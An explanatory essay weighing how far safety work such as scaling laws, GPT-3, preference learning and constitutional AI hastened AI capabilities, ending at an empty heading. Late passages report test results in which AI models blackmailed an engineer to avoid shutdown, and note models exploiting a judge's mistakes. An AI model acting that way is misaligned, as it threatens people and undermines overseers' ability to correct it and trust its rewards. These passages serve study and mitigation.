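Preference learning is of little use on a model that can't write a coherent paragraph, so anyone who wanted a useful assistant first needed a strong language model. Safety researchers at OpenAI had helped build the strongest ones. Christiano considered this a more serious charge against them than their work on preference learning. Developers could have replaced much of preference learning by fine-tuning on more example answers, but fine-tuning could not have made a weak model as capable as GPT-3.

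The charge covers GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, which followed in May 2020 with 175 billion. It also covers the scaling laws OpenAI published between the two. Amodei helped lead all three projects.

### Why safety researchers wanted larger models

In a conversation among its co-founders that Anthropic released in December 2024, Amodei said that learning from human feedback was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models weren't smart enough for it. Chris Olah, another co-founder, said that the scaling research belonged to the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought that forecasting AI trends would help people take both the team and the problem of safety seriously. Amodei agreed. One of the founders also recalled a worry from that period that AI might become very powerful without understanding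 human values or even being able to communicate with people. Language models were attractive because they have to absorb a lot of unspoken human knowledge.

The founders of an AI company have an interest in remembering their motives this way, but earlier evidence supports their account. Amodei told Hao much the same thing in 2019, before Anthropic existed, and OpenAI's safety researchers applied preference learning to GPT-2 that same year. Reducing risk was therefore probably a main reason for the work, which makes it safety-motivated.

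"The whole reason" is an overstatement, though. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without limit, and that scaling alone would not be enough. The first belief gives anyone a reason to build bigger models, whatever they think about safety.

Other people at OpenAI had their own reasons. According to Hao's *Empire of AI*, Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, wanted to test his hypothesis about scaling Transformers, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as it could but delay releasing the result, to have a lead over less careful competitors. Christiano remembers another common argument from OpenAI's early days, that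 holding back would create a hardware overhang and make later progress more abrupt.

Research meant to forecast AI progress can also hasten it. Publishing a reliable forecast that more compute will produce better models shows companies what to spend their money on.

### What the laws predict

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They measured each model's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

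The loss fell as a power of the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the training compute C, as long as the other factors were not holding it back:

- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050

The last formula applies when compute is divided optimally between model size and data. Its unit of compute is the petaflop/s-day, which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. N excludes the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into numbers.

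The loss falls predictably, but slowly because the exponents are small. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. The network's shape matters surprisingly little. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed only slightly.

A company can use the compute formula to predict a model's loss, as GPT-3 illustrates. Its training took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Dividing 3.1 × 10⁸ by 3,640 gives about 85,000, and raising that to the power 0.050 gives a predicted loss of 1.76. With a tenth of the compute, the predicted loss would have been 1.98. The additional compute should therefore raise the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token from about 14% to 17%. OpenAI reported in its GPT-3 paper that the trend had continued for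 another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute, C, between model size and data. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.73 and the amount of data to C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model about five times larger but train it on only about twice as much text. Larger models learned more from each token, so the most efficient approach was to train a large model and stop early, when its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

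They assumed that researchers typically trained until the loss was within 2% of that level. They calculated that a model 2.7 times larger could reach the same loss with 65% less compute. That is a compute-equivalent gain of 2.9, or about five months of progress if effective compute grows 11.6 times a year.

The scaling laws may have mattered more for the confidence they gave OpenAI than for what they saved. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that these results had partly justified the effort to train GPT-3. OpenAI could make a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 with a good idea of how well it would predict text. But the formulas don't predict which abilities come with a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide what look like sudden changes in capability. Nobody could have used the loss curve to predict GPT-3's ability to pick up a new task from a few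 examples in its prompt, which is what impressed other researchers.

### Who else had found them

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar laws more than two years earlier. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used roughly 50 years of processor time to study translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power law in the amount of training data, usually with an exponent between 0.07 and 0.35. Better network designs lowered the error without changing the exponent. The researchers suggested that companies use such curves to decide whether to collect more data and how to design their computing systems.

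That paper's stated aims were better products and cheaper planning, not safety. It isn't entirely independent of Amodei, though, because Hestness and colleagues cite a speech recognition paper he had led at Baidu, in which the performance of a model of fixed size improved as a power of the amount of training data.

In September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper, came a law that covered model size and data together. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, tested it on six image datasets and three text datasets. Apart from a correction for models so small that they are practically guessing, it has the form

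error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E,

where E is the error that no amount of scaling removes. On two of the largest datasets, they fitted the law to models with up to a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data, then predicted the error at full size to within about 5%.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that this paper, which made similar predictions, appeared after they had completed their own work. The basic finding is therefore a clear case of multiple discovery, and its replacement delay is close to zero.

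OpenAI's paper did extend the earlier work to a much larger scale. Rosenfeld and colleagues had used language models of at most 41 million parameters and 100 million words of text. OpenAI's largest model was 37 times as large, and its dataset had 160 times as many words. More importantly, OpenAI treated compute as the budget and explained how to divide it. A company choosing a model to train could not have got that answer directly from the earlier papers.

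Still, a few lines of algebra lead from Rosenfeld's law to a rule for dividing compute. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger has to make do with about 1% less data. The split is best when the benefit of a slightly larger model exactly equals the cost of the lost data:

αA ÷ N^α = βB ÷ D^β.

Solving this together with C = 6ND gives a model size proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and an amount of data proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). Measuring α and β accurately at large scale is the difficult and expensive part. A company about to spend millions of dollars on one training run has a strong reason to try smaller ones first, so someone would probably have made these measurements within about a year of planning a model the size of GPT-3.

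### The recipe was partly wrong

In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a different recipe, based on more than 400 training runs, in which model size and data should grow at about the same rate. To test it, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher on most tests while using the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Their formula for the loss had the same form as Rosenfeld's law. With values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.45 and the data as C^0.55.

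Gundlach and colleagues cite later studies that traced OpenAI's error to three causes. The models were small, the parameter count left out the embeddings, and every run had a warm-up of the same length. The warm-up is the start of training, when the size of the adjustments gradually increases. A fixed warm-up takes up a larger share of a short run than of a long one, and embeddings make up a larger share of a small model than of a large one. Fixing the warm-up and leaving out the embeddings therefore both distort the comparison between small and large models.

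In the original paper, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas contradicted each other at very large budgets, because the compute law predicted a lower loss than such a slowly growing amount of data could support. They estimated that the laws would break down by about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, a range that includes GPT-3's training compute. They also noted that Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had found the opposite relationship, with data growing faster than model size. The two teams were asking different questions, since the Baidu team looked for the smallest model that could fit each dataset, but the disagreement was a reason for caution. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded instead that "Big models may be more important than big data."

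The paper may have slowed down developers who believed it. Gundlach and colleagues give a factor of 3.7 for the later correction at the compute budget of a typical notable model of 2023, which equals about six months of growth. A developer who followed the paper's recipe could therefore have lost slightly more than the five months it appeared to save. The penalty rises with compute. At GPT-3's budget, about 24 times that of the typical 2023 model, their formulas give a factor of 11, or nearly a year.

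That calculation assumes that developers followed the paper's recipe, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that for many models nobody knows which recipe the developers used. OpenAI itself did not follow the paper closely. As Gundlach and colleagues write the recipe, GPT-3's compute should have gone to a model with about 510 billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens. A more generous reading, which accounts for the number of examples processed at once, gives about 310 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens. OpenAI chose 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the 2022 formula, OpenAI's choice still wasted about two-thirds of the compute, equivalent to five months of growth.

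OpenAI had little reason to think the departure wasted much compute. Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that a model 0.6 times the ideal size needed only 20% more compute, and a smaller model is cheaper to serve to customers.

Later developers may have copied GPT-3's token count instead of using the formula. Like GPT-3, Gopher and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 were trained on about 300 billion tokens, although Gopher was 60% larger than GPT-3. Google's T5, which predates OpenAI's paper, has only 11 billion parameters but was trained on about a trillion tokens. T5 is a different type of Transformer, and one model isn't enough to show what the whole field would have done. But the comparison suggests that some companies would have used more data if OpenAI had published nothing.

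The paper probably made large training runs somewhat less efficient between 2020 and 2022, but it also made companies more willing to attempt them. Which effect was larger depends on how many companies decided to train a large model because of the scaling laws. In Hao's account, GPT-3 itself did the most to alert other laboratories, so the published laws may have brought in few new competitors.

The scaling laws did affect the timing of Anthropic's founding. A person who left OpenAI with Amodei told Hao that the laws meant training costs would keep rising, so anyone hoping to build a competitor was "on a clock". Four of the 2020 paper's authors were among the founders of Anthropic in 2021. In 2023, Anthropic said it generally did not publish capabilities research, including work that makes language models more efficient, because it didn't want to speed up progress. Under that policy, the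 paper would probably have stayed inside the company. But keeping it secret wouldn't have changed its effect on Anthropic's founding, because the people involved already knew the results.

### Who else was building large models?

The decision to train GPT-3 is harder to replace than the scaling law formulas, because it required committing an unusual amount of hardware to a single model. The announcement dates of comparable models give some idea of how far ahead OpenAI was.

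| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Months before or after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 15 before |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | 9 before |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 7 before |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | 3 before |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | – |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 200 billion | 11 after |
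| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204 billion | 12 after |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 15 after |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 19 after |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 23 after |

Nvidia, Google and Microsoft built their models before they could have seen GPT-3, and the largest model's parameter count grew elevenfold in the year from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG. At that pace, another lab would have reached 175 billion parameters in early 2021, eight or nine months after OpenAI did. But the pace might have been slower without GPT-2, because Nvidia had essentially enlarged GPT-2's design and Microsoft used Nvidia's software to train Turing-NLG.

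Google's work is better evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI. T5 grew out of the company's own research on BERT, an earlier language model, and used about a tenth of GPT-3's compute. In January 2020, Google presented a chatbot called Meena, which had only 2.6 billion parameters but used roughly a third of GPT-3's compute because Google trained it on the same text many times. In June 2020, Google published a mixture-of-experts translation system with 600 billion parameters. This system is very unlikely to have been a reaction to GPT-3, because the GPT-3 paper had come out only a month earlier.

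If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite, GPT-3 was about a year ahead of the trend projected from T5 and about five months ahead of the one projected from Meena. Google had the hardware and was already running training jobs nearly as large, but it had not decided to spend that much on a general-purpose text predictor.

The models released in 2021 are better evidence of how quickly others could follow GPT-3 than of when they would have acted unprompted. Huawei, Naver and AI21 Labs all chose sizes close to GPT-3's, and Huawei and Naver were building Chinese and Korean counterparts. The three companies needed only 11 to 15 months, which shows that the technical obstacles were modest once OpenAI had demonstrated that the result was worth having.

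Gopher is a mixed case. Irving argued for large language models in a memo to DeepMind soon after October 2019, well before GPT-3. Hao reports that GPT-3 then convinced the laboratory to put more resources into them. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 but did not announce it for a year, so it was about seven months behind OpenAI rather than the 19 months between the announcements. However, Irving had brought the memo from OpenAI, where he had been on the safety team. A counterfactual in which safety researchers stayed out of language models altogether would have to exclude the memo as well as GPT-3, and Gopher would then probably have come later.

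GPT-3's influence on PaLM is less clear. Google had been building its own large models since T5 and Meena, but PaLM's developers had nearly two years to learn from GPT-3.

### Ellen's case against inevitability

Ellen disputes the view that somebody else would soon have scaled up language models if Amodei's group had not. He argued in 2025 that no other company was prepared to train Transformers on text at that scale, and that even Google, which had invented the Transformer, held back from training on copyrighted text. He bases his estimate of at least a few years on this argument.

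Much of the supporting evidence comes from Hao's book. Many researchers inside OpenAI doubted that GPT-3 would work, and some argued that a more gradual approach would be more scientific and predictable. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and Amodei insisted on using all of them at once to train a single model. Other leaders backed him, but the size of the jump in scale seems to have owed a lot to him.

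The supercomputer may itself have depended on GPT-2. Bill Gates was the last holdout against Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI. He was not impressed by robots and video games, and wanted an AI that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which swayed him just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Ellen thinks that without the investment, OpenAI might have run short of compute or even collapsed, since it was losing money and paying for some of the most sought-after researchers.

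Hao's strongest evidence is that Google's and Meta's leaders were reluctant to fund very large models after GPT-3, even when their own researchers asked them to. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, disliked OpenAI's approach and did not expect it to produce real scientific advances. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu treated large language models as one project among many. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for a technology without clearly explaining what it would look like and what it would be good for. Hao concluded that other Silicon Valley companies and investors had also waited for ChatGPT before spending heavily on scaling.

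If executives rejected a similar jump in scale even after seeing GPT-3, they would probably not have approved one sooner without it. This is a good reason to doubt that rivals were about to make the same jump in 2020.

The argument wrongly treats training a model like GPT-3 as the same decision as betting a company on language models. Outside estimates put the cost of GPT-3's computing time at around $5 million, which a research group at Google could spend without asking the chief executive to reorganise the company. Several groups spent that much or more before ChatGPT. PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and Meta's researchers, who had to scrape together their own hardware, released a 175-billion-parameter model in May 2022. Huawei built PanGu-α in China, where, according to the researcher, nobody could have founded another OpenAI.

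These examples all came after GPT-3, so Ellen could answer that their developers were following OpenAI's lead. But Google trained T5 on hundreds of gigabytes of text scraped from the web, much of it under copyright, seven months before GPT-3. The claim that nobody else was training Transformers on huge amounts of scraped text is therefore wrong, although OpenAI did go much further in model size.

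Another reply is that Alec Radford and Sutskever would still have been at OpenAI if Amodei and his allies had refused to take part. Radford built the first GPT model in 2018, Sutskever officially directed the scaling of these models, and neither was part of the safety team. Ellen acknowledges that they and others at OpenAI shared the work. Without Amodei and his allies, Radford and Sutskever would still have had the Transformer, OpenAI's computers and a strong interest in making the models bigger, but they would have had fewer good engineers and probably a less ambitious plan.

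In that case, OpenAI might have trained a model of 10 or 20 billion parameters first, as its more cautious researchers preferred, and reached something like GPT-3 six to twelve months later than it did. If OpenAI had trained neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3, a delay of one to two years seems more likely. Google was five months to a year behind in compute, but it would have needed its own reason to build a very large general model, and the smaller companies would have had nothing to copy. These are rough guesses, because the evidence on what executives would have chosen is much weaker than the evidence on capacity.

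Ellen's figure of at least a few years is easier to defend for a public chatbot than for the model behind it. Google kept its own chatbots from the public until competition from ChatGPT pushed it to release them, and similar reluctance elsewhere could have delayed a public chatbot by a year or more after the technology was ready. But OpenAI's willingness to release products came more from Altman than from Amodei. According to Hao, Amodei had not wanted GPT-3 to go on sale so soon and felt that Altman had misled him.

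Even the shorter range supports Christiano's view of which charge is stronger. Preference learning made assistants of a given quality available perhaps 3 to 11 months early, whereas if safety researchers had stayed away from language models, GPT-3 and everything developers built on it would probably have arrived six to twelve months later. The two delays overlap, because OpenAI could have developed preference learning further while it waited for a better model. Christiano's estimate of a few days for his own contribution also covers part of this history, but he was one of many contributors, and Amodei was mainly responsible for the decision to build GPT-3 as large as possible.

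## Constitutional training and AI feedback

Preference learning takes tens of thousands of human comparisons, and a developer who changes the definition of a good answer has to collect new ones. In December 2022, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which describes a way to replace many of these comparisons with a model's judgements. The paper gives mainly safety reasons for the work. AI systems will become harder for people to check as they approach or exceed human abilities, so Anthropic wanted to learn whether models could help supervise other models. It also wanted to spend less time collecting labels, which is useful to any developer, whether or not they care about safety.

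### Criticism, revision and ranking

The method begins with an assistant trained on human preferences to be helpful, which will also help with harmful requests. In Anthropic's example, a user asks how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The developer then tells the assistant to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It replies that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The developer asks for a rewrite, and the assistant advises the user not to hack the network.

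Each principle of the constitution consists of an instruction to criticise an answer and an instruction to rewrite it. Anthropic wrote 16 principles for this stage, many of them similar, and picked one at random for each round of revision. About 183,000 prompts went through four rounds each. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the prompts and the revised answers, leaving out the criticisms, and mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

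In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model, the feedback model, sees both answers and a principle, for example to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The researchers record the probability it gives to each answer. Suppose it gives 80% to a refusal to hack the wifi and 20% to the hacking advice. The loss for training the reward model is then

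−0.8 × ln P − 0.2 × ln(1 − P),

where P is the reward model's predicted chance that the refusal is better. The loss is lowest when P is 0.8, which means the refusal scores ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39 points more than the advice. Reinforcement learning then works as it does with human comparisons.

In another test, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose. It then put nearly all the probability on one answer, and models trained on these probabilities gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. With this limit, no comparison pushes two scores more than 0.41 points apart.

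The AI comparisons covered only harm. The reward model learned helpfulness from about 135,000 human comparisons, so the method still relied heavily on ordinary preference learning.

### Less harmful, but not more capable

Crowdworkers tested the models in open-ended conversations, choosing between two replies at each step. The finished constitutional model was less harmful than a model trained on human labels for both harm and helpfulness, and only slightly less helpful. It also almost never avoided a sensitive question, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant had often refused to discuss controversial subjects. After revision alone, before reinforcement learning, the constitutional model was both more harmful and less helpful than the one trained on both kinds of human label.

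The comparison somewhat favored the constitutional model over models trained on human feedback, because part of its advantage came from a change in what Anthropic asked for. The human labels about harm dated from a period when Anthropic's workers had rewarded evasive answers, but the people testing the new models had instructions to prefer the answer that engaged with the question when both were equally harmless.

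AI feedback also made that change easier, because Anthropic could apply the new standard by rewriting some instructions instead of collecting new human labels. For instance, when too much training made models preachy, the researchers reworded the principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

These experiments provide no evidence that the method made models more capable. After each round of revision, one reward model rated the answers as less harmful, but another rated them as less helpful.

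### Which part could speed up capabilities?

Written principles and AI feedback can be used separately. DeepMind had already trained Sparrow with written rules and human judges, and a developer can ask a model which of two answers is better without giving it a constitution.

Early evidence suggests that the model's judgements mattered more than the written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, using more principles did not clearly change how harmless the revised answers were, though it seemed to make them more varied. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared a prompt that only asked which answer was better with one that included detailed rating instructions. The detailed instructions brought the model's choices closer to people's on only some tasks, while asking the model to reason first helped consistently.

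A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" contains no information that would help a model write better code. But AI feedback could speed up capabilities progress by making labels cheaper, providing more of them, and judging answers that people can't easily rate.

Lee and colleagues tested the quality of AI labels directly, which Anthropic had not done. They had a large version of Google's PaLM 2 model judge pairs of answers, trained a reward model on those judgements, and used it to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2. They trained another copy of the small model on human judgements, then had people rank the two small models' answers.

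| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to supervised fine-tuning | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to supervised fine-tuning | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

People rated 88% of responses to harmful prompts as harmless when the model was trained with AI feedback, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for supervised fine-tuning alone. As in Anthropic's experiments, AI feedback's clearest advantage over human feedback was in avoiding harm.

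AI feedback should be compared with human feedback, because companies were already using human feedback. The two worked equally well for summaries and helpful conversation, so the compute-equivalent gain in quality from AI feedback was about 1, which corresponds to no time saved.

### What cheaper labels are worth

AI feedback saved money. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. At those prices, the roughly 183,000 comparisons about harm in *Constitutional AI* would have cost about $11,000 to label with a model and $122,000 to label with people.

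The saving of about $111,000 is 2% of the estimated cost of GPT-3's computing time. If a company spent it on 2% more compute, it would gain the equivalent of about three days of progress, given that effective compute grows 11.6 times a year. Cutting the price of labels elevenfold is therefore very different from an elevenfold compute-equivalent gain.

The saving matters more to researchers with small budgets. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), cheap AI labels let many people experiment with preference learning who could not afford to before. Some of them may have found improvements that the large companies later adopted, but nobody has measured how many.

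Labels from experts are also far more expensive. If each comparison needed a $50 judgement from a doctor or programmer, 183,000 comparisons would cost about $9 million. AI feedback would save nearly all of that if the model judged as well as the expert. According to the textbook, researchers have not fully established where AI labels are better than human ones, and large projects will probably need some human feedback eventually.

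More labels help less than their number suggests. Lee and colleagues added AI labels to human ones and saw no improvement over the human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining the two might work. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are biased but not very noisy. Collecting more labels averages out noise, but a model that wrongly favours long answers will keep doing so however many comparisons it makes. A statistical review with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), likewise warns that a biased or overconfident AI judge can distort what the trained model learns.

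Large companies may have valued the time AI feedback saved more than the money. When a company changes its definition of a good answer, it can have a model relabel all the data without waiting for contractors to learn the new instructions. If each round of human labelling takes two to three weeks and the company needs two or three rounds while developing a model, AI feedback saves at most four to nine weeks. These figures are guesses about a typical project, and the saving is smaller if staff can do other useful work while they wait.

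### Can a model teach itself?

AI feedback could speed up progress much more than this only if models learned things from it that they could not learn from people. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, the judge was much larger than the model being trained, so some of the improvement may have come from the judge's greater knowledge. But when the judge was the same size as the model, people still preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the larger judge.

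In another experiment, the small model scored answers directly from 1 to 10, without a separate reward model. For helpful conversation, the judge and the model in training started out identical, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve by using its own judgement, probably because recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. This doesn't mean it has learned new facts.

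In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 judge its own answers, trained it on the results, and repeated the process with the improved model, for three rounds in all. The model got better at both following instructions and judging answers. The researchers argued that superhuman systems will need superhuman feedback, because a reward model that learns only from people may be limited by human performance.

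The final model beat Claude 2 and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. But the test also uses a language model as its judge, and a model trained to score well with one AI judge may have an advantage with another. The human ratings reported by Lee and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence of better answers.

Later researchers found limits to this approach. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the existing methods did poorly in mathematics. A model that can't tell whether a proof is correct can give itself little useful feedback on writing one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that if the judge stops improving, its feedback stops helping and the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Researchers responded by training the judge as well, using a model's assessments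 of its own judgements.

AI feedback therefore probably contributed little to the rapid progress in mathematics since 2024. It is better suited to writing, advice and other tasks without a single correct answer, where people would otherwise judge the responses.

### From constitutions to rubrics

According to the 2025 textbook, AI feedback has become a default method of post-training, with too many examples to list easily. That is good evidence of popularity, but it doesn't show how much worse the models would be without it. Many papers cite *Constitutional AI* only as background. Even when a company says it used the method, only a comparison between models trained with and without it could show whether another method would have worked as well.

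The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) not only cites constitutional AI but says that DeepSeek used "the constitutional AI approach" where answers were hard to check automatically, with DeepSeek-V3's own votes as the feedback. DeepSeek also tested the model as a judge on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two answers. It averaged 87.0 with a single judgement and 89.6 with the majority of six. The second score was slightly above that of the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

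DeepSeek says the approach significantly improved its model's results in subjective evaluations, but gives no figure. It does give figures for training on outputs from its reasoning model R1, which raised an earlier model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 74.6% to 83.2%. The report is good evidence that DeepSeek used AI feedback, but not that DeepSeek-V3 depended on it. DeepSeek's version of constitutional AI also seems to consist mainly of the model's votes, supplemented by written principles.

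Written instructions became more important in 2025, when developers began using detailed rubrics as rewards. A rubric is a list of things a good answer should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes rubrics of 7 to 20 items for each question. In a medical example, an essential item is that the answer names a particular kind of CT scan as the most sensitive test for a stone in the tube between the kidney and the bladder. Essential items have a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4, optional ones 1 or 2, and common mistakes −1 or −2. An answer that names the right scan (5) and explains why it works (3) but makes a common mistake (−1) would have a total score of 7.

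Rubrics weaken the argument that only AI feedback could speed up capabilities. A rubric item can give the grader a medical fact, unlike a general principle such as "choose the less harmful answer". Written criteria can therefore improve a model's ability if the person writing them knows more about the subject than the model does.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI had its Kimi K2 model use three sets of rubrics to compare the answers it gave to open-ended requests (*Kimi K2 Technical Report*, 2025). One set described the assistant's basic values, another was meant to stop the model from exploiting the reward, and staff wrote the third for particular kinds of request. Moonshot first used existing preference data to teach the model to judge. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the judge on problems with checkable answers, hoping that this would also improve the model's judgement on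 other tasks. Moonshot credits the combined training with better creative writing and complex reasoning, so the rubrics' own contribution is unclear.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that mid-sized models often apply complicated rubrics poorly. Its solution is to train the grader first, using scores that several of the strongest available models give each answer. The grader learns to match their median score on each item. Much of the judgement therefore comes from models that other companies built, probably with human feedback.

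By 2026, DeepSeek had replaced the usual kind of reward model altogether. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rubrics, having the model grade its own work, and improving both the grading and the answers with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says this improved performance with only a small set of human annotations, but doesn't say by how much.

DeepSeek and Moonshot don't mention *Constitutional AI* when describing their rubric training, though their methods clearly resemble it in combining written criteria with a model's judgement. But rubrics were already familiar from exam marking, and by 2025 researchers had been using language models as graders for years, so someone could have combined the two without having heard of Anthropic's constitution.

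### Claude's constitution in 2026

Anthropic has used constitutional training for its Claude models since 2023, and it published a new constitution in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude. Unlike the 2022 version, which was a list of separate principles, it mostly explains the reasons for that behaviour, with a few absolute prohibitions, because Anthropic expects a model that understands the reasons to cope better with unfamiliar situations. Claude uses the constitution to write training documents and conversations and to rank possible answers, so AI feedback is now one of several uses.

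Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) have since measured some of the effects in *Teaching Claude Why*, working mainly with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested the models in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. Including good ethical reasoning in the examples reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

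The researchers got the same result with much less data by instead using conversations in which Claude helped a user think through an ethical problem. Claude drafted each answer, reviewed it alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Training on the rewritten answers cut misbehaviour to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. This is the clearest evidence that revising answers under a constitution can matter a lot, although both the constitution and the models had changed since 2022.

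Training on documents about the constitution also helped, even though they didn't show Claude how to respond in the tests. In another experiment, training on these documents and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

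All these effects are on behaviour. Training on 3 million tokens of the advice conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as training on 85 million tokens of the earlier examples. This 28-fold reduction in tokens can't go into the formula that converts compute-equivalent gains into months of progress, because Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether the training made Claude better at mathematics, programming or anything else that more compute would improve.

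Better behaviour could still speed up the use of AI, since customers are unlikely to give important work to an agent that might blackmail them. This effect is real but hard to measure with fictional tests. It depends on whether companies would otherwise have withheld their agents or released them.

### Who else would have found it?

Other researchers had already published much of what went into *Constitutional AI*. The paper cites three projects from 2021 and 2022 on criticism and feedback in ordinary language, and describes their methods as very similar to its own first stage. These projects were not all independent of the safety field, however. Ethan Perez co-wrote both one of them and *Constitutional AI*, and Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper on preference learning, was on the team behind another.

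Using models to label data was also an older idea. Lee and colleagues cite work from 2021 that used a language model to do this more cheaply than people could. Google's LaMDA predicted the quality of its own replies, although it learned to do so from human ratings. By late 2022, a developer who wanted AI feedback only had to use a general language model as the judge and train on its choices.

*Self-Instruct* (2022), which came out in the same month as Anthropic's paper, describes another cheap way to get training data. A pretrained model writes new tasks and answers, starting from only 175 tasks written by people, and is then trained on those that pass a filter. Like Anthropic's method, this reduced the need for human labour, but it was a different discovery because it didn't involve a model ranking answers. A few months later, researchers used it with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to create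 the training data for a chatbot called Alpaca.

Several similar methods followed in 2023. In May, *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) combined written principles with an extension of Self-Instruct. In August, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, had a model based on Meta's LLaMA write instructions for existing web pages, then pick the best examples to train on. After two rounds, it beat all other LLaMA-based models on a public leaderboard, excluding those trained on a stronger model's outputs. These researchers could have read Anthropic's paper, so their work is weak evidence of independent discovery.

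The timing also depended on how good the models were. In *Constitutional AI*, larger models were better at identifying the more helpful, honest and harmless of two answers, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would soon match reward models trained on human labels. Before about 2022, few groups had a model that could judge answers well enough. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, anyone could pay to use one. Researchers soon began grading chatbots with language models because human evaluation was slow, and turning those grades into training labels takes little extra work.

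### A few days to two months

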